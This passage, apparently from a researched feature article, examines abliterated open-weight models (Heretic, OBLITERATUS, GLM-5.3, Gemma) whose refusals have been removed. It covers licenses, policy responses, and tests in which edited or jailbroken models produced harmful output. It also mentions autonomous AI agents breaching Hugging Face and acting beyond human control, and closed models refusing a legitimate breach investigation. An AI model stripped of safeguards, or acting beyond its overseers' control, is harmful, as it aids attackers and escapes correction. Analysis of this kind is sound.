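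Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering finished models to everyone. The difference matters for people without the skill or hardware to edit a large model, who would be most affected if a host took finished models down. It matters less for models that fit on a home computer, because Heretic can edit those with little help from the user.

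GitHub, which hosts the code of Heretic and OBLITERATUS, is more permissive. According to *Intelligence Alert*, a May 2026 briefing from the law firm Akerman, GitHub allows code with potential for misuse because it has educational value and a "net benefit to the security community." Hugging Face's rules apply to the models rather than the tools, so if it began to remove abliterated models systematically, people could still use the tools to make new copies. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic available in that event.

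### What model licenses allow

A developer can also restrict a model through its license. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers make their lists of forbidden uses binding by putting them in licenses or terms of service, though enforcement is uneven. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), for example, expressly covers people who run the company's models on their own computers.

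Google's Gemma Prohibited Use Policy, which applies to Gemma 3, forbids illegal and malicious uses, as well as attempts to get around safety filters. Abliterating Gemma 3 could therefore breach the terms before anyone asks the edited model a harmful question, though it is debatable whether a refusal learned in training counts as a safety filter.

Alibaba released Qwen 3 under Apache-2.0, a standard software license with no list of forbidden uses. Anyone may change the model and distribute or sell the result if they include the license and mark the files they changed. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights under the MIT license, which is similarly permissive, so Abliteration.ai doesn't need Z.ai's permission to edit the model and charge for access.

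Even a strict license is hard to enforce against people who use a model privately. Google could ask a host to take down a published copy, but it would have to act quickly. Weidmann told the *Financial Times* that he had removed the restrictions from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Insider's Russian summary of the newspaper's investigation. In its public response to the investigation, Google didn't mention licenses and called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models."

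Z.ai instead held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. This may have given defenders time to prepare, but it did not limit what people could do with the weights after their release.

### The demonstration in Congress and what followed

In late April 2026, NCITE, a counterterrorism research center in Omaha, demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives, WXXI News reports. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that it was frightening how readily available such software was on "kind of the black market." He warned that people could use it to manipulate others, destroy lives and build weapons of mass destruction.

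Anyone can download abliterated models for free from a well-known public website, and most of this software isn't on a black market. This makes the models easier to get than Ogles suggested, but it also means that ordinary rules for hosts could apply to many of them.

Congress doesn't appear to have passed any law on abliterated models since the demonstration. In early September, Gizmodo reported that no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The Trump administration introduced a framework in August that asks the largest developers to voluntarily submit new models for a safety check, but it exempts open-source models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses a model's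 answer to break into a computer, whether or not the model was edited.

Congress has since discussed other problems. On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents that act beyond human control. Josh Hawley, its chair, argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers, but the hearing ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). His idea would be hard to apply to an abliterated model. If someone used Abliteration.ai's service to cause harm, a court would have to decide whether the faulty product was Z.ai's original or the copy whose refusals Abliteration.ai had deliberately removed.

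In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the closed chatbots Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its investigators got past each one's safeguards within 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience to put together attack plans that GAO judged largely viable. In response, Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, promised a hearing on AI risks early in the new Congress.

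GAO's result complicates the case for rules aimed only at abliterated models, because a patient attacker can also get help from a closed model. But the closed services refused some requests and suspended accounts during the tests. Someone running an abliterated model on a private computer has no account to suspend and doesn't need to spend hours getting around refusals.

The law firm Akerman expects policymakers in the United States, the European Union and Britain to reconsider whether open-weight AI is a dual-use technology (one with both civilian and harmful uses) that needs distribution controls.

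### Demonstrations, anecdotes and warnings

Most public evidence about the danger of abliterated models comes from tests. *Financial Times* journalists, working with the security company Alice, used Heretic to remove the restrictions from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The edited model answered a question about a lethal poison that the original had refused to answer. A modified Gemma 3 wrote texts describing the sexual abuse of children and code for stealing credit card data. Like TechCrunch's test and NCITE's demonstration, these results show what the models will write, but not that anyone has used them to hurt people.

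Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 come closer to measuring ability. In September, its researchers found that the model wrote working attack code for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, they removed the model's guardrails with abliteration and other techniques, and it then complied with every harmful request. Together, the results suggest that an attacker could get real help from an edited GLM-5.3. But the 12% applies only to known vulnerabilities, and a model can comply with a request without fulfilling it competently.

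The evidence of actual misuse is much weaker, and NPR calls its own evidence anecdotal. Several people on X said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI what explosives it would take to destroy a building in the United States. The person may have been boasting, and the model may have been fine-tuned rather than abliterated. The forum post that recommended Heretic for scam calls is no stronger as evidence.

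None of these reports traces a completed attack to an abliterated model. The July breach of Hugging Face, one of the best-known AI attacks of 2026, came from agents that OpenAI had created. Still, the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare. Developers have no record of what their models do on private computers, so an investigator would usually have to find the computer itself.

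Security companies have given the most vivid warnings. Alice writes that abliterated models explain how to build a dirty bomb as readily as they proofread emails. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said that nearly the best AI capability was now available to anyone "with no guardrails." Both companies sell protection against such threats. Alice also helped with the *Financial Times* test and supplied NPR with the forum post, so neither is fully independent evidence. Anthropic, which thinks governments and other groups will probably use models like GLM-5.3 to cause harm, competes with Z.ai. These commercial interests don't make the warnings false, but they are a reason to look for evidence from others.

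### Who should have an unrestricted model

Weidmann's main argument for keeping abliterated models available is that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the existing power structure will become permanent. He told NPR that a very small group of companies now decides what AI may say. OpenAI and Anthropic do decide which organizations can use their most capable security models, so the problem he describes is at least partly real.

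The argument works best for refusals that protect those in power, such as a model's refusal to discuss a massacre its developer's government denies. It is much less persuasive for refusals about weapons that could kill thousands of people, because wide access would also give power to the few who want to use them. It also fits a downloaded model better than a paid service such as Abliteration.ai, whose customers still depend on a company that decides what its models will refuse and can change those decisions.

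Weidmann also claims that most demand for abliterated models comes from legitimate research, according to a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). He may be right, but privacy hides both research and misuse, so it is hard to see how he could know. Even if most users are harmless, a few could do enough damage to outweigh the benefits. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risk, partly because nobody can take back a model after its release.

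Security work is the most concrete benefit that supporters of these models cite. When Hugging Face investigated the July breach, it had to analyze more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. It first tried closed models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM 5.2 on its own servers. It concluded that defenders should have a capable model ready to run themselves before an incident, according to The Hacker News' *World's Largest AI Model Repository Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026).

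The case is strong evidence that refusals can obstruct legitimate work in an emergency, but weaker evidence for abliteration, because an ordinary open-weight model was apparently enough. Neither Hugging Face nor the press described the company's copy of GLM 5.2 as abliterated. Approved access to a closed model might also have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the attacker's data and stolen credentials to another company.

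SC Media reports that some security firms value abliterated models for advanced red-teaming, in which testers imitate an attacker to find weaknesses, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. In the small models that David and Gervais tested, fine-tuning improved security work far more than removing refusals did.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates the risks of AI, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them to cause harm. The comparison fits fairly well with the work of Zhao and colleagues, which suggests that an abliterated model may detect the harm in a request and help anyway. But a sociopath may pursue his own goals, whereas the harm Yoon predicts comes from the user.

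Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries more about how these models respond to a user's plans. He described abliterated models cheerfully praising the idea of building a bomb, and he fears what this could do to someone with no other social contact. Weidmann has told critics in general that AI is a tool for finding information, much like a search engine. This doesn't address Hunter's concern, because a search engine doesn't praise the user's plans.

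Hunter bases his concern on what he saw in use, not on a measured comparison of edited and original models. The cheerful tone probably comes from the training that made the model a friendly assistant, and the edit removes the refusals that would have interrupted that tone. If so, someone editing the model could make it less encouraging without restoring its refusals. Some parents have accused closed chatbots of a similar problem, saying the chatbots encouraged their children to harm themselves.

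Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn." He would like researchers to look for a middle course between models that only their developers control and models with almost no restrictions. One possibility is a model that users can customize without removing every safeguard. García-Ferrero and colleagues came close to this by removing a large Qwen model's political refusals while leaving others in place, but anyone who can download such a model can still remove the rest.
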